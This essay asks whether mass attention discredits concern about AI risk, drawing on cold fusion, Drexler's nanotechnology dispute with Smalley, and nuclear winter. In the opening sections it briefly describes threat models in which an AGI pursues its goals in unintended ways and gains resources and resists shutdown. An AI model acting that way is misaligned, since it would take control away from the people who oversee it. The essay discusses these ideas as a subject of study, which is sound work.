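# Whether Mainstream Attention Can Discredit Concern About AI Risk

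## The worry that publicity will discredit AI risk, and how to test it

AI risk is the concern that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to the loss of human control or human extinction. Most versions centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The core of the argument, as the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that an AGI might find unintended ways of achieving the goals people set it, with disastrous results for humanity. Because the catastrophe has not happened, those who warn of it depend on other people being willing to consider an argument. For years they have disagreed about whether mass attention, which the concern received in 2026, would make people more or less willing to do so.

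Some people who were concerned about AI risk expected publicity to discredit it. On the internet forums where much of the early discussion took place, some argued that the public does not weigh dangers by probability and scale. On this view, people react to blood, sex and broken taboos, which is why stem-cell research drew far more comment in the press than the statistical methods that were remaking AI in the same years. An unprecedented danger from software would not move them. If famous scientists did manage to alarm the public, the press would overreact, and people would be unable to tell the warning from scares about vaccines and foreign workers. A later worry was that AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change had in the United States, where politicians of one party made it their issue and those of the other then felt bound to oppose action on it.

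The strongest version of the worry is that publicity spreads awareness of AI risk much faster than understanding of it. The case for AI risk takes some hours to learn, and most people who hear of the concern will never spend that time. They have familiarity without depth, meaning that they have heard of AI risk but can't explain the argument for it. They fill the gap with popular associations, which are links to things they already know, such as a film, a billionaire, a movement with odd habits or a failed prophecy. Scientists and officials see the same films and newspapers as everyone else, and many of them first meet the concern second-hand. The worry is that they will judge it by these associations and read no further, and that by the time events correct them it may be too late to act.

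There is some evidence that even AI researchers can be familiar with concerns about AI risk without knowing them in depth. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of the experts surveyed did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and resist shutdown. Some 58% did not know "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Experts who did not know such terms tended to be more sceptical of the risk, and the survey's author suggests that cartoonish versions of the concern, such as *The Terminator*, have received more attention than the technical literature. That explanation is conjecture. People who already worry are more likely to read about the subject, which would produce the same correlation, and a researcher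 may not know a term simply because their colleagues don't use it.

Other advocates were encouraged by the publicity. By the spring of 2023, large American news outlets had run articles on AI and human extinction, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had all spoken of the danger, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for caution. These advocates thought that anyone who still kept quiet for fear of looking strange was overestimating how strange the subject seemed. In their view, the Overton window, the range of views people can voice respectably, had widened and would probably keep widening. They also objected on democratic grounds that it is patronising to keep an argument from the public to protect the argument's credibility, and noted that public understanding of climate change has driven a good deal of action despite partisan disputes.

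Much of this disagreement is about the effect of having famous supporters such as Musk and Hawking. Optimists think these names make it safer for a nervous graduate student to take AI risk seriously, while pessimists think the public will remember the celebrities instead of the argument. Neither side can blame publicity campaigns for the link with science fiction, since cinema audiences had watched machines turn on people in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) long before most campaigners began. Staying silent would not have removed that link, and campaigners could only hope to give the public another way to think about AI risk.

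### How association could discredit a concern

A concern is fringe when people with standing in a field treat it as undeserving of a reasoned answer, not merely when few people believe it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position on AI risk rigorously, with a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Academics may have published so little because they think the concern doesn't deserve an answer, or because they think the burden of proof lies wholly with those who warn of the risk.

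Scientists have something to gain from deciding whose claims deserve an answer. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists attribute selected qualities to science to distinguish it from activities they call non-science. Philosophers had long failed to find a test that separates the two, but people still draw the line every day. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Drawing this line brings scientists intellectual authority, jobs, money and freedom from political interference, and they deny the first three to the people they exclude.

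Gieryn's chief example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when Britain had few paid posts for scientists. The Church was responding to cattle plague and cholera with national days of prayer. Tyndall backed an experiment to have the nation pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious row. Tyndall also had to deal with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs suggested that the country could progress without scientists. He needed a different description of science against each rival, and in Gieryn's account scientists choose whichever description best sets science apart. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, covers disputes from phrenology to organic farming and finds no stable criterion for what counts as science in any of them.

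An AI researcher who competes for grants and public trust thus has a motive to avoid ideas the public associates with *The Terminator*, and that association is a convenient test for what to exclude from the field. Excluding an idea can still be justified despite this motive, as it was with alchemy.

*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) reprints a 2015 essay in which Price described the reputation trap, which keeps a discredited subject discredited. The subject has such a bad name that anyone who looks into it with an open mind gets a bad name too. Outsiders stay away to protect their careers, and insiders already count as cranks, so their evidence persuades nobody. People justify their contempt for the subject by pointing to the failure of early experiments, but they ignore reports that newer experiments have succeeded because those reports come from a contemptible subject. This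 reasoning is circular, so the subject's bad reputation is never tested.

Price grants that such traps are useful in ordinary science, which could not function if it kept reopening every question. They become dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea would do far more harm than investigating it needlessly, and he was thinking about catastrophic risks from early on. In 2012, while planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn, he remarked to Rees that some of its subjects had a reputation as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and thought that this was why the project mattered. They meant to use Cambridge's good name to offset that reputation. People concerned about AI risk could thus seek respectability first, a course between silence and a mass campaign.

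Price sums up the underlying principle as "Big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it must be before anyone may ignore it. He takes the principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that an emergency ward accepts many false alarms so that it misses few heart attacks, while a criminal court lets more guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. One objection is that the principle would forbid everything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This answer will satisfy readers who accept the people making those estimates as experts, but fewer readers will do so if concern about AI risk has a bad reputation.

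Price drew the trap from cold fusion. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, by passing a current through heavy water between palladium and platinum electrodes. Most of the groups that tried to repeat the result failed. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, use the recollections of the Caltech physicist David Goodstein as a guide. Goodstein thought that physics had rejected the claim within five weeks, at a meeting in Baltimore on 1 May; Messinger and colleagues date the rejection some months later, around the time of a largely negative report to the US Department of Energy in November. By 1994 Goodstein was calling cold fusion a "pariah field", in which crackpots flourished because nobody outside bothered to criticise the work and nobody inside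 dared to. A second review for the Department in 2004 was milder than the field's reputation, with a third of its eighteen reviewers at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions. From 2015 Google spent $10m on a re-test by about thirty researchers. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the team kept it so quiet that some members of lead chemist Curtis Berlinguette's own group did not know. They tested 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat. Their *Nature* article, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect but allowed that the rejection of 1989 might have been premature. In 2025 Berlinguette showed that electrolysis could push extra deuterium (heavy hydrogen) into palladium and so raise the rate of fusion there by 15%. This does not confirm the 1989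 claim. As Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) explains, his apparatus fires high-energy ions into the metal, which Fleischmann and Pons never did, and it yields less than a ten-billionth of the energy it consumes.

This history is better evidence for the reputation trap than for cold fusion. A trap would produce the secrecy at Google, and also the experience of Rob Duncan, an expert in measuring energy whom the CBS programme *60 Minutes* sent to inspect an Israeli laboratory in 2009. He came back convinced that the excess heat was real, and a prominent professor then contacted him in anger and refused to go through the data with him. But *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, replied to Price's essay that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that fusion should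 produce. When well-funded scientists looked again, they found nothing either. Price's open mind has not always served him well. In 2015 he thought fraud or error was an increasingly unlikely explanation for the reactor that an Italian inventor, Andrea Rossi, claimed to have built. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him an $89m success fee, and by Price's own account a demonstration in Stockholm in 2017 did not inspire great confidence. Messinger and colleagues still rate the field's prospects highly, but they disclose that some of them work in it.

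The case has a more serious limit as evidence about publicity. Cold fusion lost its standing because laboratories could not repeat the result. Announcing it at a press conference made the fall more public and irritated physicists, and Price allows that the two chemists may have brought some of this on themselves, but no film or celebrity made a sound result look ridiculous. Cold fusion is evidence that a bad reputation can sustain itself, but other cases are needed to show whether publicity can create one.

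Warnings can also lose credibility through the crying-wolf effect, in which people believe later warnings less after an earlier one appears to have failed. Predictions that something will happen by a certain date are the most exposed, because anyone can see the date pass. Undated warnings avoid this problem, but officials can always put off acting on them. If people heed a warning and avert the disaster, the warning looks groundless to anyone who did not follow the work to prevent it, which is known as the prevention paradox. Publicity makes the crying-wolf effect worse by increasing the number of people who remember the date but know nothing of that work.

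### Whose belief, and why it went

A claim that a concern "lost credibility" is hard to check without knowing who stopped believing it. At least four audiences matter. Ridicule or fatigue can turn the public away from a concern without any scientist changing his mind. Scientists in adjacent fields decide whether students may work on a subject and whether journals will review it, and boundary work and the reputation trap operate chiefly among them. Funders usually take scientists' advice, though some like to go against it. Politicians listen to all three groups and to each other, through party cues, the signals by which political leaders show their supporters and opponents what to think about an issue. Researchers who study asteroid impacts used the phrase "giggle factor" for the laughter they met among officials and colleagues, a small audience that controls budgets.

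Cold fusion shows how differently these audiences can treat the same subject. Price records that in 2016, when most physicists still avoided it, the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives said it was aware of "recent positive developments" in the field and asked the Secretary of Defense for a briefing. Private investors were already funding work, and Messinger and colleagues describe how ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, later put about $10m into eight projects. A historian who read only physics journals would have concluded that the subject was abandoned throughout this period.

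If an audience stops taking a concern seriously after it becomes famous, fame may not be the cause. The concern may have been wrong, as was probably the case with cold fusion as a claim about energy. People may have fixed the problem, leading to the prevention paradox, in which the danger looks exaggerated because the harm never came. Or groups with something to lose may have attacked the concern. Each explanation predicts different evidence. If the concern was wrong, doubts should follow new data, and critics should cite those data. If people fixed the problem, there should be records of spending and repairs, and specialists should still believe the danger was real after the public has stopped. If interested groups attacked the concern, opinion should divide more by financial interest or political party than by expertise.

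Interests can lead people to dismiss a warning that has had no publicity, as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 illustrates. Price retells how engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours on the eve of the launch that freezing weather could make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation against launching. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from a customer that wanted to launch, then overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The engineers had helped to design the system and spoke in private, and no film had made their worry seem ridiculous.

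In practice these explanations overlap. Price uses the term "epistemic slurs" for words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which express disdain while seeming to describe. He warns that people with other motives can use them to attack an opponent's reputation instead of the arguments. "Doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely, can work in the same way. When an industry adopts such a word, its interests motivate the attack, but the attack relies on the word's popular associations, so it is hard to tell how the concern would have fared if the word had not been available. Industry is also said to benefit from the concern itself. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.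 Price objected that the editors had no body of expertise to set against scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a prominent figure among those worried about AI risk.

Six earlier concerns have passed through popular culture and left enough of a record to examine: nanotechnology (with its "grey goo" of runaway self-copying machines), nuclear winter, overpopulation, the year 2000 computer problem, climate change and asteroid impacts. All six became famous, so they can't show how the same concerns would have fared in obscurity, and concerns that faded without public attention left little to compare them with. Still, one can usually establish the order of events, and often the reasons people gave at the time for no longer listening.

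## Nanotechnology and the "grey goo" scenario

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers about a technology that did not yet exist, which he called nanotechnology. Chip-makers carve small things out of larger pieces of material, whereas Drexler proposed machines the size of bacteria that would build products by joining molecules piece by piece. He expected such machines to make almost anything, precisely and without pollution, to repair human cells and to open the solar system to settlement, but he also thought they could end life on Earth.

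Drexler's central device was the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description of it as a box supporting a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a coded tape and sends signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy and parts. The arm places each part on an unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Since the arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human one, Drexler reckoned it could move about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements a second would be slow. With the right tape and enough energy and materials, an assembler could build a second assembler and copy the tape. Drexler called such a system a replicator.

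He estimated that a replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes. Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every thousand seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times, to about 68.7 billion. If the atoms are carbon, all these machines together weigh about 1.4 milligrams, and someone watching the bottle might not have noticed them. After another thirty doublings, which take a little over eight hours, they weigh roughly a tonne and a half.

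The calculation assumes that the chemicals never run out. In a bottle they soon would, and the copying would stop. "Grey goo" is the scenario in which the replicators escape this limit by feeding on living things. According to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), such a machine would have to carry complete instructions for copying itself, use plants and animals as raw material, move around, and lack any built-in limit. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and, in a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he included the scenario because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers.

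### Drexler's standing before the scare

The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, traces Drexler's first supporters to the space-colony movement, in which he had worked as a student. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, recruited from it when they founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. Software millionaires and ordinary programmers gave money, and *Time*, *Fortune* and *The Economist* ran favourable articles. This publicity made Drexler controversial among scientists, especially because he did no conventional laboratory work. Enthusiasm from advocates of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them, also hurt his standing with them. Cryonics advocates had never been able to explain how revival would work, and assemblers that repaired cells seemed to offer an explanation. *Engines of Creation*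 had a chapter on the idea, and Drexler spoke at cryonics conferences.

Critics scorned Drexler and his followers early on. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) called his followers "The Cult of Nanotechnology". In 1991, a Stanford engineering professor whom McCray quotes said Drexler was too far out to be taken seriously. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times article, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an interviewee described the community as in many ways "a fan club", obsessed with an idea it could not yet test.

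President Bill Clinton announced what became the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research funding programme, at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000, three months before the article that set off the popular scare about grey goo. McCray finds that the scientists and officials who had put the initiative together in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's contributions, so the scare cannot explain his exclusion. Publicity may still have led to it, but it would have to be the publicity of the late 1980s, which reached readers of technology and business magazines. Some accounts mistakenly place the initiative later, including Muehlhauser's (2017) *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which says President George W. Bush created it in 2003. That date would put Drexler's exclusion after the scare and make it a possible result.

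In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared technologies that can copy themselves, including grey goo, and argued that people might have to give up some lines of research. Two years later the novelist Michael Crichton used the idea in *Prey*, in which, according to the University of Toronto Magazine, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, infect people and cause them to melt. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. The following year he wrote that he had never used the expression and that robots devouring the planet belonged in science fiction, but headlines had already linked him to the term.

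The British government responded by asking the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a review, so in Britain the scare led scientists to examine the subject. A poll for that review, taken in early 2004, found that 29% of British adults had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer any definition of it. Most people therefore had no opinion of Drexler to revise, even after *Prey* and the prince's comments. The public can hardly have caused his exclusion, which happened years earlier among people who knew who he was. Those people could still worry about what the public might come to think, and the chemist who became Drexler's main opponent did so openly.

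### The dispute with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), was a leading advocate of a national research programme. Journalists cited him to show that the field was respectable. MIT Technology Review assured its readers that his hopes for it were no "ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'". Yet Smalley had come to nanotechnology by reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and he told Drexler so. The popular book thus drew an eminent scientist into the field, as optimists about publicity would hope, but he then tried to drive its main idea out of the field.

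In 2000, Smalley hoped that nanotechnology would draw young people into science as nothing had since Sputnik, and he described the self-copying "nanobot" as the principal fear attached to the subject (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*). He set out his objections in Scientific American in September 2001. His article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, asked how soon such robots would arrive and gave the simple answer "never". The magazine published Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) the same month, in which Drexler predicted that the tiniest robots would transform manufacturing.

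Smalley called his two objections the fat fingers problem and the sticky fingers problem. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and a robot that builds things by picking up atoms and putting them down would need a finger to control each of them. But the fingers are also made of atoms, so they are too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They are also too sticky, since an atom may bond to the finger that holds it and not come off.

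Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical and Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed on 1 December 2003 with three further letters. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduces the exchange by observing that Smalley's objections went beyond science, since he thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. Drexler's assemblers had no such fingers and did not handle single atoms. They would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours throughout the reaction, so nothing has to hold each atom separately. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins there, manage precise chemistry without fingers.

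Smalley took this as a concession and used it to make a better argument. If assemblers work like enzymes, he argued, they need water, because known enzymes depend on it, and so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. He listed crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium among the things biology cannot build. If assemblers work without water, they require a kind of chemistry that has eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to explain it.

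Drexler answered that biology had inspired his idea, but the idea itself was mechanical. His system would be a very small factory with conveyors and computer-controlled positioning devices. It would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and meet by chance, so unwanted reactions occur. In his "machine-phase" chemistry, the machinery controls which molecules meet and at what angle. He claimed that, for suitably chosen molecules, the steps could run at millions a second as reliably as switches in a computer. He referred readers to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, for the calculations.

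In the last letter Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The reacting atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions, and a simple push along a few directions can't guide them along it. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way. He then argued that Drexler, by offering no working strategy, had implicitly conceded that the idea could not work. Smalley closed by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren, many of whom had come to fear self-copying robots, and blamed Drexler's circle for frightening them.

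Drexler won the argument over fingers, because Smalley had refuted a design that Drexler never proposed. Smalley's point about the list of workable reactions was much stronger. Drexler's reply rested on calculations, and no experiment could settle the matter because nobody had built anything close to an assembler. But Smalley was wrong to infer that Drexler had admitted assemblers were impossible because he couldn't yet say how to build one. Drexler also overreached when he treated the absence of a valid criticism from Smalley as a sign that none existed.

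### What the funders did

Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003, two days after the exchange appeared. The act gave the existing initiative a basis in law and authorised about $3.7bn over four years. Drexler had ended his second letter by asking for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, his later term for building with assemblers. An earlier version of the bill had included a study of it, but the final act called for a National Research Council study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, chemists' term for molecules arranging themselves into larger structures. The Council looked at Drexler's proposals anyway. It reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speeds or error rates such systems would achieve, and that experiments would be needed to find out.

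In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, a scientist at MIT who advised the grant-maker, says that the initiative mostly funded separate small advances in chemistry and materials science, such as new kinds of nanoparticle. He thinks Drexler's vision inspired the initiative at first and that alarm about grey goo helped turn it away from that vision, though he adds that the basic tools for molecular manufacturing did not exist in 2003. Marblestone warns that he is no expert on the history, and McCray's account suggests that the planners were less interested in Drexler from the beginning than he supposed. More usefully, he says that many scientists shunned the field because association with "speculation, dogmatism and alarm" could have hurt their careers. This is an example of Price's reputation trap, and it affected people who might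 have done the experiments.

The new funding also changed the meaning of Drexler's word "nanotechnology". In 2004 a physicist wrote in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* that the products then sold under that name were stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes. Drexler had started saying "molecular manufacturing" because "nanotechnology" now covered so much unrelated work. The researchers doing that work had good reason to separate it from killer robots. Drexler believed they did so by denying that his original idea was possible, and Smalley's case supports him. By Drexler's account, Smalley had written that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the federal initiative should go forward.

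In June 2004 Drexler tried to set the grey goo scenario aside. With Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. According to the press release, their new design replaced free-floating robots with simple robot arms fixed inside larger factories. An arm removed from its factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, and the factory itself could not move. It would also need a supply of purified raw materials, so it could not consume a forest. Growth could still be exponential because, as Drexler had told Smalley, such factories could make more factories, but nothing in the process could copy itself in the wild. A runaway replicator would take deliberate, difficult engineering, and Drexler and Phoenix saw little reason for anyone to make one. They worried more that a country could use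 the factories to produce ordinary weapons in unprecedented quantities and start an arms race or a war.

Some press coverage misrepresented the correction. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that the scientist who first raised the alarm now said there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology", but two sentences later it reported his warning of a far more serious danger from weapons. The University of Toronto Magazine attributed to the paper the view that runaway replication was "near-impossible", whereas the press release said that the laws of physics allow it. Drexler maintained that specialists had begun to abandon small self-copying machines more than a decade earlier, which suggests that the public was frightened of a design its inventors no longer favoured. When asked what he would do differently, he said he would still have described the risks, but under a duller name than "grey goo",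 and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

### Why the idea lost its standing

Luke Muehlhauser studied this history with AI in mind while working for Open Philanthropy, which funded research on risks from advanced AI. He wanted to know how other young fields had grown or failed to grow. He describes three stages in the failure of molecular nanotechnology. First, its advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. Second, they criticized and dismissed the established sciences nearest to them. Third, chemists, irritated that an unproven idea was getting more attention than their own research, did boundary work to keep the advocates out. Some chemists also wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in a lot of money.

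The order of events only partly fits this account. Drexler published a technical article on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, *Engines of Creation*. But McCray describes Drexler's early writings as short on scientific detail, and the full analysis in *Nanosystems* appeared six years after the popular book, when many scientists had already made up their minds.

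Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, in which companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The neighbouring science was cryobiology, the study of living tissue at low temperatures. According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Cryobiologists' professional societies passed over members with ties to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to keep new ones out. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own, and they asked California's Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers to shut the practice down. Muehlhauser notes that Darwin may be biased. The two cases are also not fully independent, because cryonicists were among Drexler's keenest supporters and some of their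 bad reputation may have passed to him.

Muehlhauser was very uncertain that any of this mattered. He wrote that both fields may have grown slowly because their foundational claims were questionable. This rival explanation needs a serious test, because sensible funders would not pay for machines that can't work.

The strongest technical case against Drexler came from critics who had read him more carefully than Smalley had. The physicist in Physics World thought Drexler's machines broke no physical law, but that Drexler had underestimated how strange conditions are at that scale. Molecules bombard a tiny object from all sides, so its parts would shake and flex constantly. Surfaces attract each other strongly, so moving parts would stick together. Living cells have evolved over billions of years to work with these forces, whereas Drexler's rigid gears would have to overcome them. The physicist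 judged Drexler's route to machines at this scale the least likely of the possible routes to deliver results. The same reasoning counted against grey goo, since an artificial microbe would have to outcompete natural ones at what they do best. The chemist George Whitesides had made a similar argument in *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), claiming in the subtitle that biology outmatches the futurists' fantasies.

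These arguments justify caution about funding assemblers, and they may be enough to explain why the government spent its money on materials. They don't explain why so many scientists refused to discuss the idea. The Physics World writer, who did consider Drexler's robots, observed that many had dismissed them as science fiction, "so self-evidently absurd as not to be worth considering". Cold fusion lost its standing after laboratories tried to repeat a result and failed. Nobody had run an equivalent test of assemblers, so no new finding could have caused their loss of standing. Most probably, the idea would have struggled to get funding anyway, and its popular associations, especially the early ones, turned ordinary doubt into contempt.

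Molecular manufacturing has not arrived on Drexler's timetable. In 2014 Marblestone still held that nobody had disproved the long-term possibility of programmable, atomically precise manufacturing, but he knew of no focused effort to achieve it. He thought grey goo was at least decades away, if anyone ever developed the technology, and considered any risk from molecular manufacturing within ten years extremely unlikely. By 2024, nobody had built a machine capable of such manufacturing. He thought the most promising work used biological materials, such as structures folded from DNA. Protein design, which Drexler's 1981 article had proposed as the first step, has since succeeded, and David Baker of the University of Washington won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Baker's proteins work in water, like the enzymes that Smalley told Drexler he would need.

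### A lesson for AI from the field that survived

Nanotechnology as a whole did well. In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley published a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* on what AI could learn from it, and summarised the argument in The Conversation. They recall that nanotechnology also faced fears for jobs, warnings of extinction, public protests and a bombing campaign by environmental extremists against its researchers. They think it overcame these problems because the federal initiative and similar bodies involved activists, educators, social scientists and members of the public as well as experts, a practice the 2003 act wrote into law. They argue that people who don't understand the technical details can often understand the implications. They thought AI was doing worse, because the White House was consulting company chief executives and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

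Maynard co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he helped to run the work he praises and is not a neutral judge of its success. His commentary is also mainly about how a technology keeps the public's trust, not how a warning keeps scientists' respect. The wide consultations dealt mostly with tangible risks, such as whether fine particles are toxic, and the act had not addressed Drexler's own request for a review of molecular manufacturing.

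## Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests even in countries outside the war. It reached the public in 1983, three years before *Engines of Creation*, with scientific backing that Drexler lacked. The scientists who presented it specialized in atmospheres and published in *Science*, and the US government was already funding research on nuclear war's effects on the atmosphere. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, was also a television star and described the result in a Sunday magazine before *Science* printed it.

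The hypothesis grew out of an article that the environmental journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write in 1982 for a special issue on nuclear war. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a study of how science and politics mixed in the dispute, recounts that Crutzen and his co-author John Birks first looked at damage to the ozone layer. They found little, because the superpowers had replaced many of their largest warheads with smaller ones. They then considered smoke, and quick calculations showed that it could absorb much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, soon known by their initials as TTAPS, took up the idea. Three of them had already calculated how much a 1971 dust storm cooled the surface of Mars, and had checked their method against volcanic eruptions on Earth.

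### How smoke could cool the Earth

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review by three physicists at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, breaks nuclear winter into stages. A nuclear fireball is hot enough to ignite buildings, fuel stores and broken gas lines over a wide area. If the wind is light and there is plenty to burn, a firestorm can form, in which air rushes in from every side and rises in a central column, carrying soot many kilometres up. Rain washes out some of the soot. The rest absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, into the stratosphere, where rain no longer removes it and winds spread it across the hemisphere. The ground receives less sunlight but goes on giving off heat, which passes through soot more easily than sunlight does. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail. A few frosts in the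 growing season are enough to destroy many of them.

A thin layer of soot can block most direct sunlight. The TTAPS baseline case involved more than 10,000 explosions and over 200 million tonnes of smoke, or less than one gram per square metre of the Northern Hemisphere. If a layer has optical depth τ, the fraction of direct sunlight that gets through from overhead is e^−τ. A layer with an optical depth of 2 lets through about 14%, and one with an optical depth of 4 about 2%. Doubling the smoke in this example cuts the light to about a seventh, so the forecast depends heavily on how much smoke reaches the upper air.

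Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* on 23 December 1983. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons (one megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT), with a fifth of the explosive power falling on cities and industry. In many of the large wars they simulated, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. In the baseline case, land temperatures dropped by about 35 °C. They also found that as little as 100 megatons, exploded over city centres, could keep land below freezing for months. They called the results "necessarily imprecise".

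The model behind these numbers had only one dimension, height, so it followed sunlight and heat up and down a column of air but had no winds to bring warmth in from the sea. It also used sunlight averaged over the year. The paper noted that the oceans would soften the cold, but Martin observes that most readers looked only at the abstract and tables, which highlighted the land figures. He adds that people often mistook the 100-megaton case for 100 bombs on 100 cities. It involved 1,000 bombs on a great many cities of just the right size, and he thought any realistic military use of 100 megatons would burn far fewer. According to an account he passes on, an early draft assumed a 10,000-megaton war and contained a twofold error in the density of the smoke. Correcting the error and halving the size of the war left the predicted cold unchanged. Martin concludes that the paper's technical choices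 pushed readers towards the worst case.

### Publicity before publication

*Parade*, a supplement to Sunday newspapers, put nuclear winter on its cover on 30 October 1983, almost eight weeks before the *Science* paper came out. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* puts its reach at more than ten million Americans, and Martin gives a circulation of 30 million. The cover showed the Earth half covered in grey shadow, beside the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) gave a temperature of −25 °C, the cold end of the range in *Science*, and wrote that human extinction seemed a real possibility. He said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and that only points of detail remained in dispute.

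Sagan also said that the calculation might have left out something important and that the real effects could be milder. But he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more cautious to assume that things would turn out better than calculated or worse. Price's "Big bang, low bar" makes much the same argument. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay that winter, Sagan argued for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their current size. He put the threshold for nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers had more than 50,000 weapons. Later researchers doubted that there was any sharp threshold.

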